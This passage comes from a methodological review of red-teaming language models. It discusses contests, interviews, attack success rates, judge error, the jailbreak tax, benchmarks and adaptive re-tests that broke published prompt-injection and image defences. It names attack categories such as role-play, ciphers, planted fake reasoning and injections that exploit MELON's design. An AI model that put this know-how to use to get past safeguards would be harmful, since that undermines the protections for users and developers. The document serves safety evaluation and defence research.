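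Dziemian and colleagues read this as a sign that a small number of skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, but it may only show persistence. The top 50 had about the same share of the successes as of the attempts. If the same people led on both counts, they tried far more often than everyone else but succeeded at about the same rate. However, they may have chosen harder targets, which would hide an advantage in skill.

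Anthropic's exercise is better evidence about skill because Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to workers at random. They estimated each worker's effectiveness statistically and found that some were clearly better than average and others clearly worse. Adjusting for these differences, and for how many attacks each worker made, didn't significantly change how the models compared. So uneven skill needn't spoil a comparison between models, at least when the organisers decide which model each worker attacks.

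Invention was concentrated in fewer participants than success was. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates among the successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. One participant made all the attacks based on the most widely used template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other templates also came from one person each, and nine people used the fifth. This could mean that inventing such templates takes a rare talent, or only that someone has to be the first to find each one. Rerunning the contest with different people would help show which explanation is right.

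A large crowd can also miss whole classes of attack. Anthropic staff, testing informally, got harmful output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but none of the crowd's nearly 39,000 attacks used this approach. None tried to misuse the models' ability to write code either, although the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and they suspect that mentioning code or recruiting more specialists might have produced such attacks. The method of payment may also have narrowed the search. Because workers earned more by finishing tasks quickly, some reused one request for insults and changed only the target group and the first letter of the insult.

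### What carries over from one model to another

Transfer between models follows a clearer pattern. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus.

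The spring contest produced the same pattern with an earlier set of models. A tester can therefore predict that an attack that breaks a hard target will probably break an easier one, and that the reverse is unlikely. Some of this transfer may have occurred because contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

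A model's general ability did not predict well how hard it was to break. Panfilov and colleagues had found that when the attackers were language models, a target's exam score relative to the attacker's predicted success fairly well. In the injection contest, where the attackers were human, the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science exam and its attack success rate was only −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Thirteen models are too few to refute the earlier finding, but a model's developer seemed to matter more than its exam score.

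Knowing which strategy an attacker used helped even less in predicting whether the attack would work. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to draw up a list of 27 strategies and label the attempts with them. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning for the model to adopt as its own, worked 4.3% of the time. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the overall rate of 3.2%. The target mattered far more, since the rate for the easiest model was 17 times the rate for the hardest. Each attempt had about four labels, which blurs the differences between strategies.

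### What practitioners say

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built their categories from what people said instead of testing a hypothesis. They also asked interviewees to attack a model live while thinking aloud, because people often can't describe a skill in the abstract.

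From this material, Inie and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five groups. Techniques in the first group change the language or encoding of a request, and those in the second use persuasion that works on people. Those in the third involve describing a world with different rules, and those in the fourth disguise the request as fiction or role-play. The fifth group contains general tactics, such as trying again from a clean start or asking the model for ideas.

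The interviewees mostly described their work as intuition and trial and error. One relied on "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and instead compared the techniques to a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. Inie and colleagues made this "alchemist mindset" one of the five defining features of red-teaming. They also found that individual prompts soon stop working as developers update their models, and that techniques go out of date faster than broader strategies.

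Few interviewees could state any rules, because most had no system for recording their prompts or the results, which made patterns hard to find. Many said they ought to have such a system. Some did work methodically. One combined each of 10 to 20 approaches with each of several sensitive attributes, such as race and age, to see which combinations made a model fail. Another had the testable idea that formal, correctly spelled instructions get better answers because bad questions tend to get bad answers in the text that models learn from.

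The interviews also contain forecasts that can be checked against later events. One interviewee had heard that the classic form of prompt injection seemed not to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether it had lasted less than a year. Almost three years later, Gray Swan's contestants carried out thousands of successful injections, which illustrates how easily a skilled person can read too much into a failed attack. The same interviewee expected attacks that exploit ambiguity about what is appropriate to outlast blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. In the contest, attempts that openly told the model to break its rules still succeeded 3.4% of the time, slightly more than average, but this isn't a fair test of the forecast because the contest involved only injections.

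*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team since 2021. It reports that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One reason is that an attacker can combine weaknesses in several parts of a commercial product, not only the model. Another is that gradient methods use the model's weights, which most products don't give attackers. In one operation, a model that read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared inside a picture. The paper doesn't count how often simple methods did better, so this lesson is based on the team's experience rather than a measurement.

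Some of Microsoft's lessons are principles that others could apply. For example, testers can predict that harmful instructions hidden in an encoded message will fail on a small model that can't decode it, so they can skip such attacks. The team's automated tool, PyRIT, includes PAIR and TAP and lets testers test far more than they could by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to decide which risks matter, to judge answers in fields such as medicine, and to notice when a reply would hurt someone in distress. They leave open how red teams should standardise their work so that others can understand the findings.

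They are less careful about theory. To argue that nobody will ever finish securing AI, they write that a long enough prompt can produce any output with a non-zero probability, but the theorem of Wolf and colleagues needs a stronger assumption than non-zero probability.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published recommendations after a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and companies. Participants agreed that red-teaming has no established best practices. CSET warns against treating red-teaming as a guarantee of safety. It recommends regular testing of whole systems, more openness about methods, and a list of best practices published by a standards body.

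Two of its suggestions concern measurement. The first is that red-teamers should also attack an unguarded version of the model, as a control. If they can't get dangerous help even from that version, their failure on the guarded one is no evidence that its safeguards work.

The second suggestion is to compare versions of a model by the edit distance of the prompts needed to get past each version's safeguards. Edit distance measures how much one text differs from another. It is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure effort. A person may need an afternoon to find the one word that gets a prompt past the safeguards, even though a program can scramble a hundred characters in an instant.

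### Whether an art can have principles

Red-teaming may have principles even though red-teamers talk about intuition and alchemy, because people often follow rules they can't state. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few of them could explain why before a linguist pointed out the rule. The physics of balance is regular whether or not Polanyi's cyclist understands it. An expert who calls her work an art is describing how she experiences it, and somebody else may still find regularities in it.

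The vocabulary is also weak evidence because any interviewees who spoke of magic may have been repeating a joke from the same social circle instead of reaching the same conclusion separately. The interviewee who most liked to speak of spells and demons said that the terms came from group chats on Twitter and from an older joke that machine learning resembles alchemy. Inie and colleagues recruited many of their interviewees through other interviewees.

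There are regularities in which attacks succeed and who finds them. Anthropic's workers differed in effectiveness by more than chance, and attacks on hard models transferred to easier ones in both Gray Swan contests. Inie and colleagues also cite a study of 92 people in which participants without special training could jailbreak models, but those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often.

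Cataloguing techniques is a first step towards finding the regularities. The lists from the interviews and the injection contest overlap considerably, even though the first came from people describing their methods and the second partly from software that sorted hundreds of thousands of attempts. Both include role-play, false claims of authority, encoded text and fake system messages. Programs can use such lists too, as PAIR does with its three tactics. But the catalogues mostly describe what people try and are still far from a theory. The 27 strategies had nearly equal success rates, so knowing which one an attempt uses hardly helps predict whether it will work on a given model.

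A stronger case for craft is that the skill lies in responding to details that no short rule could capture. Inie and colleagues come close to this when they say that automating the process loses something of the craft. They may be right, and the flat success rates fit the idea that execution matters more than the choice of technique. That would limit how much a textbook could teach, but the skill could still be measured, as GPT-Red's can.

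### Who takes part

Contestants and interviewees are self-selected, which limits what we can conclude from them. A contest shows what its entrants could do for the prizes on offer, not how well an average security professional would do, or a criminal group with months to work and no wish to share its methods. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) distinguishes three groups: expert red-teamers, specialists in the subject of the attack, and crowdworkers. A result from one group need not hold for the others.

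The rules of a contest also determine what people look for. The spring contest rewarded the number of successes and their speed, while the one that Nasr and colleagues ran paid extra for the shortest working prompt. In the injection contest, attackers saw the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, so they had more information than real attackers usually do. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any additional filters, so the results apply to the models alone, whereas Anthropic's bounty tested its classifiers.

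Interviews also have gaps. Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, which favours those with successes to show and excludes anyone working in secret. Of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners they approached, only four agreed to take part. People may also remember their work as tidier than it was. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on 22 interviews with people who build or reuse red-teaming data, tried to reduce this problem by basing its questions on what each person had published. *Organization Matters* (2025) asked red-teamers in companies and universities the same questions to compare their answers.

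Self-selection matters most when contestants find nothing. In 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds of the injection contest, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model across all 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly, but they could switch to another model at any time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so an attack that could have worked may have failed on its only try. Opus may have had no weakness in those 24 scenarios, or contestants may have been unlucky or given up too soon.

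## Comparing methods by attack success rate

Success rates in red-teaming studies range from 3.2% for the contestants in Gray Swan's injection contest to 100% for some automated attacks. The gap doesn't measure how much better programs are than people, because the contest figure is the share of attempts that worked, while the automated figures are mostly shares of requests. A request often counts as broken if any one of hundreds or thousands of attempts works. To be a science, adversarial search would need a common scale for success rates.

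### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has a definite value only once a threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. Two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each estimate is accurate.

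Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming studies to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on standard care. These numbers describe the patients in the trial. To call the treatment better, researchers have to generalise to other patients and decide that three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects and cost. No competent researcher would compare two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, but Chouldechova and colleagues think red-teaming studies often do the equivalent.

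One of their examples is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for GCG, the standard gradient attack, on a Llama 2 model. Their attack varied the settings that control how a model picks its words. For each request, they drew 392 responses, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and asked a judge whether it was harmful. For GCG, they drew only one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each response, 392 responses will include at least one success 98% of the time.

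Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 requests from that study, drawing 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings. When they counted one response per request, about 20% of requests succeeded under almost every setting. When they used the same responses but counted a request as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the rate was much higher at high temperatures, which make the model's word choice more random.

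Temperature matters when the tester counts the best of 49 responses, but hardly at all when the tester counts only one, because it changes how the chances of success are spread over the requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% under either rule. If every request instead has a 20% chance of success on each response, the rate is still 20% for one response but above 99.9% for the best of 49. Raising the temperature moved the Llama models part of the way from the first case towards the second by giving a small chance of success to many requests that previously had none.

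Simply repeating a request can appear as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, the best method scored 88% on this model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who allows a new jailbreak 50 tries should show that it beats 50 tries of the plain request, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N.

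### People and programs on Crucible

Two attack success rates can be hard to compare even when they use the same definition of success, because one may be calculated per attempt and the other per challenge. Crucible is a public site, run by Dreadnode, where people attack protected language models, for example to extract a secret from a database, and where each success can be verified automatically. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of the site's challenges. A paper could report the attack success rate from this data as 1.97%, the share of attempts that succeeded, or as 48.79%, the share of the challenges users tried that they eventually solved.

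Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. But automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 8 attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always produce one. The difference in volume could therefore explain the whole advantage, even if each automated attempt was no better than a manual one. The categories themselves also partly reflect volume, because the team's first sorting rule classed sessions of more than 1,000 requests as automated and those of 10 or fewer as manual.

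Users also chose their own methods. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, and someone who does write one may be more skilled or determined than average. More than half of the cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated also included manual sessions. Automation still had the higher solve rate in 25 of the 30 challenges, so its lead doesn't come only from a different mix of challenges. However, very few people used automation on some of them. The study is good evidence that people who automate solve more challenges, but weak evidence that they solve more because they automate.

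### Judges and empty jailbreaks

Most studies of harmful requests have no secret to check, so they depend on a judge. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 with requests translated into Scots Gaelic. The original paper showed the start of a reply that seemed to give instructions for a bomb. The full replies that Souly and colleagues got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In these empty jailbreaks, the model stops refusing but gives the attacker nothing useful.

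Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal as zero and any other reply as the average of two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. To test it against other judges, they paid five people to rate 1,361 responses, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, and how well its ranking of jailbreak methods agreed with the human ranking, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse.

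| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for stock phrases of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| An earlier GPT-4 judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, with a written rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, as a small trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

The phrase search exaggerated success and, more seriously, tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. It gives a high score to any method that stops a model from refusing, even if it leaves the model too confused to help.

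A judge can also distort a comparison between two models. If h is the share of real successes that it recognises, f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, and α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

hα + f(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The first model looks much easier to break only because the judge makes different errors on the two models.

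Changing the scoring method has also reversed the ranking of two real models. When Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion scored one of their attacks with a set of fixed rules, it succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Attack success rate can mislead if the requests are badly chosen, even when the judge makes no mistakes. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers such questions gets a high attack success rate just for being helpful.

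### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, and few judges know enough to say whether a weapon design would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by using questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse questions on maths or biology, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing refusals. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

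tax = (B − J) / B

A jailbreak's tax is the share of the original model's accuracy that it removes, with the jailbroken model scored only on the questions it answers. With PAIR's rewritten requests, the tax on school maths reached 91% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose accuracy fell from 94% to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many examples of compliance before the request, reduced accuracy only slightly. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax, so ranking attacks by success rate may be a poor guide to which one gives the best help.

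Souly and colleagues, by contrast, had found PAIR to be one of the most effective jailbreaks. The results probably differ because their judge scored how specific and convincing a reply was, while Nikolić and colleagues checked whether it was correct. Rewriting a request can produce a fluent answer to a slightly different question, which would score well with Souly and colleagues' judge but poorly on correctness.

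Nikolić and colleagues also found that the tax was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for smaller ones. However, the newest study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a lower tax for a more capable model. It tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

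Ciphers account for much of the difference between models. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used a cipher to disguise the request, and Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Some attacks don't require the model to decode anything. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that gets a request past a classifier, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, probably because it leaves the question unchanged.

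Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. The drop was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in an early test on a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell 40% on average. The main experiments covered one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Their results also mean that success rates can't be adjusted by a standard amount, because the loss depends on the model, the attack and the task.

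### Standard benchmarks

One remedy for mismatched studies is to test all methods and models in the same way. *HarmBench* (2024) was an early large attempt, with 18 attack methods, 33 models and a shared classifier as the judge. It also standardised the length of the models' replies, after finding that measured success fell as replies grew longer. Chouldechova and colleagues see this drop as a symptom of a faulty judge, since adding text to a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. Fixing the length makes the conditions equal but does not correct the judge's errors. The mix of requests also affects a benchmark's success rates, because requests set in a realistic personal or narrative context succeed substantially more often, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026).

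The most recent large benchmark comes from MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared tests for AI systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. Across the eleven attacks in the results, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points called the resilience gap. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, but the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer. The team also couldn't reproduce some of the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because those papers defined success differently.

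The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which, given the average, implies that it was close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of their replies. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which of these explains the drop.

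A model can't be safer against an attacker than against an ordinary user, because the attacker can also send the plain request. For example, a model might give unsafe answers to 10 of 100 plain requests but refuse everything that resembles a known jailbreak. Its measured unsafe rate would be 10% without an attack and 0% with one, but an attacker could still get those 10 answers. The model appears safer under attack only because the benchmark's attacks replace the plain request and don't change after a refusal.

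That is a general weakness of static attack sets, which apply every technique whether or not it suits the target. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time in the MLCommons tests, while several other categories got them less than 15% of the time. A real attacker would drop the weak techniques and adapt the strong ones. The team had also chosen the attack settings that worked best on three models. Two were from older generations of model families in the test, and the third was one of the eight targets. A low score on such a list may mean only that a newer model resists attacks that worked on older ones, and an adaptive attack may still succeed, as in Nasr and colleagues' re-tests.

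### When rankings are sound

Maple and colleagues don't claim that their exact percentages are reliable. In their validation tests, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, but the measured averages were 11% and 19%. The validation set probably contained harder cases than the full run. If so, the judge's error rates in the full run are unknown, and nobody can use them to correct the results.

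Their defence is that comparisons between systems can still be sound, because all the systems face the same judge. The formula for judge error supports this up to a point, since it can also be written as

measured rate = f + (h − f)α

If a judge flags the same share of unsafe responses for two models, and the same smaller share of safe ones, the model with the higher true attack success rate also has the higher expected measured rate. For example, if the judge flags 84% of unsafe responses and 5% of safe ones, true rates of 10% and 30% become expected measured rates of about 13% and 29%.

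The size of the difference is less reliable than the order. MLCommons grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and a model with a ratio of 3 or more gets the lowest grade, "Poor". In this example the true ratio is 3, but the measured ratio is 2.2, so the model gets a "Fair". Dividing by the reference model's rate removes an error that multiplies every rate by the same amount, but it doesn't remove false alarms, because they add to the rates.

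A ranking by attack success rate is reliable only if the judge makes similar errors on every attack and model being ranked. Souly and colleagues' results show that this condition can fail badly across attacks, since the phrase search made its largest errors on particular kinds of jailbreak. Maple and colleagues accept that their judge's errors may also vary between models, for instance with the length and format of replies. A tester can check by having people label a sample of responses from each model and each attack, then calculating the judge's error rate for each.

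A ranking also deserves more trust if it holds under reasonable changes to the test, as Fable 5's lead in Franco's study did under every voting rule for the judges. Feng and colleagues found that attacks can change places as attempts increase, so attacks need to be compared at the same number of attempts, and preferably at several different numbers. The difference must also be larger than chance would produce. With 264 plain requests per model, random variation alone could move a rate of 11% by nearly 4 points in either direction.

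A ranking of models that passes all these checks still applies only to the attacks in the test. A developer could move its model up the MLCommons ranking by training it to refuse anything that looks like a known template, but someone who writes a new template might break the model as easily as before.

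## How often searches miss flaws that are there

An attack success rate counts only the attacks that worked. To estimate a search's detection power, researchers also need to know which flaws it missed. They can have a second team attack a defence that its designers couldn't break. They can also take a model known to have a flaw, because someone planted it or proved that it exists, and see which searches find it.

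### Image defences that passed their designers' tests

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested image defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It covered all nine accepted papers that argued, but did not prove, that their methods withstood white-box attack. Under the new attacks, six of the defended classifiers labelled at most 9% of images correctly. A seventh labelled 55% correctly, which counted as a partial break.

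All seven defences spoiled the gradient that the designers' attacks relied on, so those attacks failed to find adversarial images that still existed. Some defences cleaned each image with a step that has no usable gradient. Others altered the image at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. Still others used such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

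Athalye and colleagues found a way round each obstacle. If a cleaning step g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can run the step as usual but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The attacker handles random alterations by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and handles a long chain of computation by rewriting the problem using a variable that avoids the chain.

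The study also lists five signs that a gradient attack is malfunctioning:

- An attack that takes one large step beats one that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the image without limit.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

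None of these should happen if the attack works properly, so a tester can use the list to catch some false null results without inventing a better attack. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although some defences that spoil the gradient don't show the signs on it.

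The two defences that didn't depend on spoiled gradients both trained the classifier on attacked images. One, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15%. Mądry and colleagues had already run all five checks themselves.

After that, designers tested their defences much more carefully. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences whose designers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences and broke every one. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply to the first message.

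The tools needed for these attacks already existed, so Tramèr and colleagues blamed the designers' methods. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without asking what the new defence required. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had warned that existing attacks might well fail on a new defence, because researchers had tuned them all on earlier ones.

Other designers had set the attack to maximise the wrong objective. Suppose a defence combines a classifier with a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack optimised only to fool the classifier may keep producing images that the detector rejects, however long it runs.

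Tramèr and colleagues thought that published attacks were partly responsible, because papers usually show the attack that worked and leave out how anyone thought of it. They therefore tried to teach the craft in print by writing up each of their own attacks from their first reading of the defence's paper, including their early guesses. Their main conclusion was that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

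*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that combines parts of published adaptive attacks to suit each defence. The paper compares the program with AutoAttack, then the best automatic test, on 24 defences. For ten models, the new program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images, and it did about as well or better on the rest. AutoAttack had therefore missed flaws in at least ten cases. Choosing and combining the parts no longer required an expert, although people had invented them.

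Image defences remain weak. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds none that combines practical robustness, a proof and reasonable computing requirements. Training on attacked images still helps somewhat, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

### Why people still had to attack language models

Nasr and colleagues, who re-tested language-model defences in a paper presented at USENIX Security in 2026, write that in most of computer security the best attacks come from human ingenuity with some help from software. The exceptions are problems that reduce to simple search, such as guessing passwords. Image classifiers were another exception, and researchers automated attacks on them early because gradient descent took little compute and beat anything a person could do by hand.

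The same researchers expected a similar result with language models, and built gradient attacks and language-model attackers. These were slow, needed a lot of compute and tuning, and often did worse than skilled people. Without a dependable automatic attack, designers of defences tested them against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a standard attack such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier.

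That account dates from October 2025. Their own search program tried many disguises and encodings, but they noticed no strategy that was new to the literature. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since found a kind of attack that its developers hadn't seen before, so search programs may now depend less on people for ideas.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic search and a public contest, choosing for each defence whichever they thought most likely to work. The table shows the results of the automated attacks. Where the base model could vary, the figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, where they are for Llama 3.3 70B.

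| Defence | How it should work | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
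| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a dummy request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

How far a defense falls from its original results depends partly on the base model. Spotlighting, for example, let through only 1% of the fixed attacks when combined with MetaSecAlign's specially trained model, but 28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A designer who tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have seen the problem without any adaptive attack.

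The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5 Mini, which Nasr and colleagues tested alone and with seven defences. They used tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle things like email and travel bookings. The fixed attack, a single standard template, never worked in any of the eight set-ups. The adaptive search succeeded on 47% to 81% of the same scenarios, which is dozens per set-up, so a tester who relied on the template would have missed all of these flaws.

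GPT-5 Mini is also one of the exceptions to the headline success rate of over 90%. PIGuard is another, since the search succeeded against it on only 49% to 71% of scenarios, depending on the base model. But PIGuard also blocked a lot of legitimate work, cutting the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their modest advantage if someone tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

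Two of the attacks show how close a successful search can come to finding nothing. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. With a full description, the search found that an injection could tell the agent to behave differently during the second run, and success rose to 95%.

The trained attacker's scores against Data Sentinel were uniformly low at first. Partway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked, then improved quickly until it could bypass the defence. A tester who had stopped early would have reported no successful attack and could not have told from the scores that success was near.

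### What the contestants found

The contest drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know which challenges included a defence.

In 29 scenarios, the contestants and the search program attacked the same model and defence on the same task. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, so a working attack existed. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. That figure is therefore a direct estimate of the program's detection power, though a rough one, because the scenarios share models and defences and the program ran only once per scenario.

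With detection power of 69%, a null result would lower a 95% prior probability of a flaw only to 85%. A second run would help, but probably less than if the two runs missed independently, in which case both would miss only about 10% of the time. A scenario that the first run misses is probably harder than average, so the second run is likely to miss it too.

Three people in the contest attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than it, so the contest doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. People did so well collectively because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario, each with different ideas. Nasr and colleagues expect the program would also benefit from several independent runs.

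The contestants' success rates per attempt are a poor measure of how well the defences work. Nasr and colleagues list 30 pairs of challenges that differ only in whether a defence was present, and in 17 of them the success rate was higher with the defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. It seems more likely that different people attacked the two versions, or that they used on one what they had learned from the other, than that the defence helped attackers that much.

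### What a re-test can measure

Altogether, Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr and their colleagues broke 32 of 34 defences. Designers rarely publish a defence that they have broken themselves, so this result doesn't show that their own tests miss 94% of flaws.

Suppose designers think of 100 defences, 95 of them flawed. Their tests expose 80 of the flawed ones, and they publish the remaining 20 defences. If a second team then finds the flaws in the other 15, it will have broken 75% of the published defences, even though the original tests caught 84% of the flawed ones. Re-tests therefore estimate how likely a defence is to be flawed after its published tests found nothing. That probability depends on how many defences were flawed to begin with, as well as on how often the tests detect flaws. It may be more useful than the detection rate to someone deciding whether to trust a new defence.

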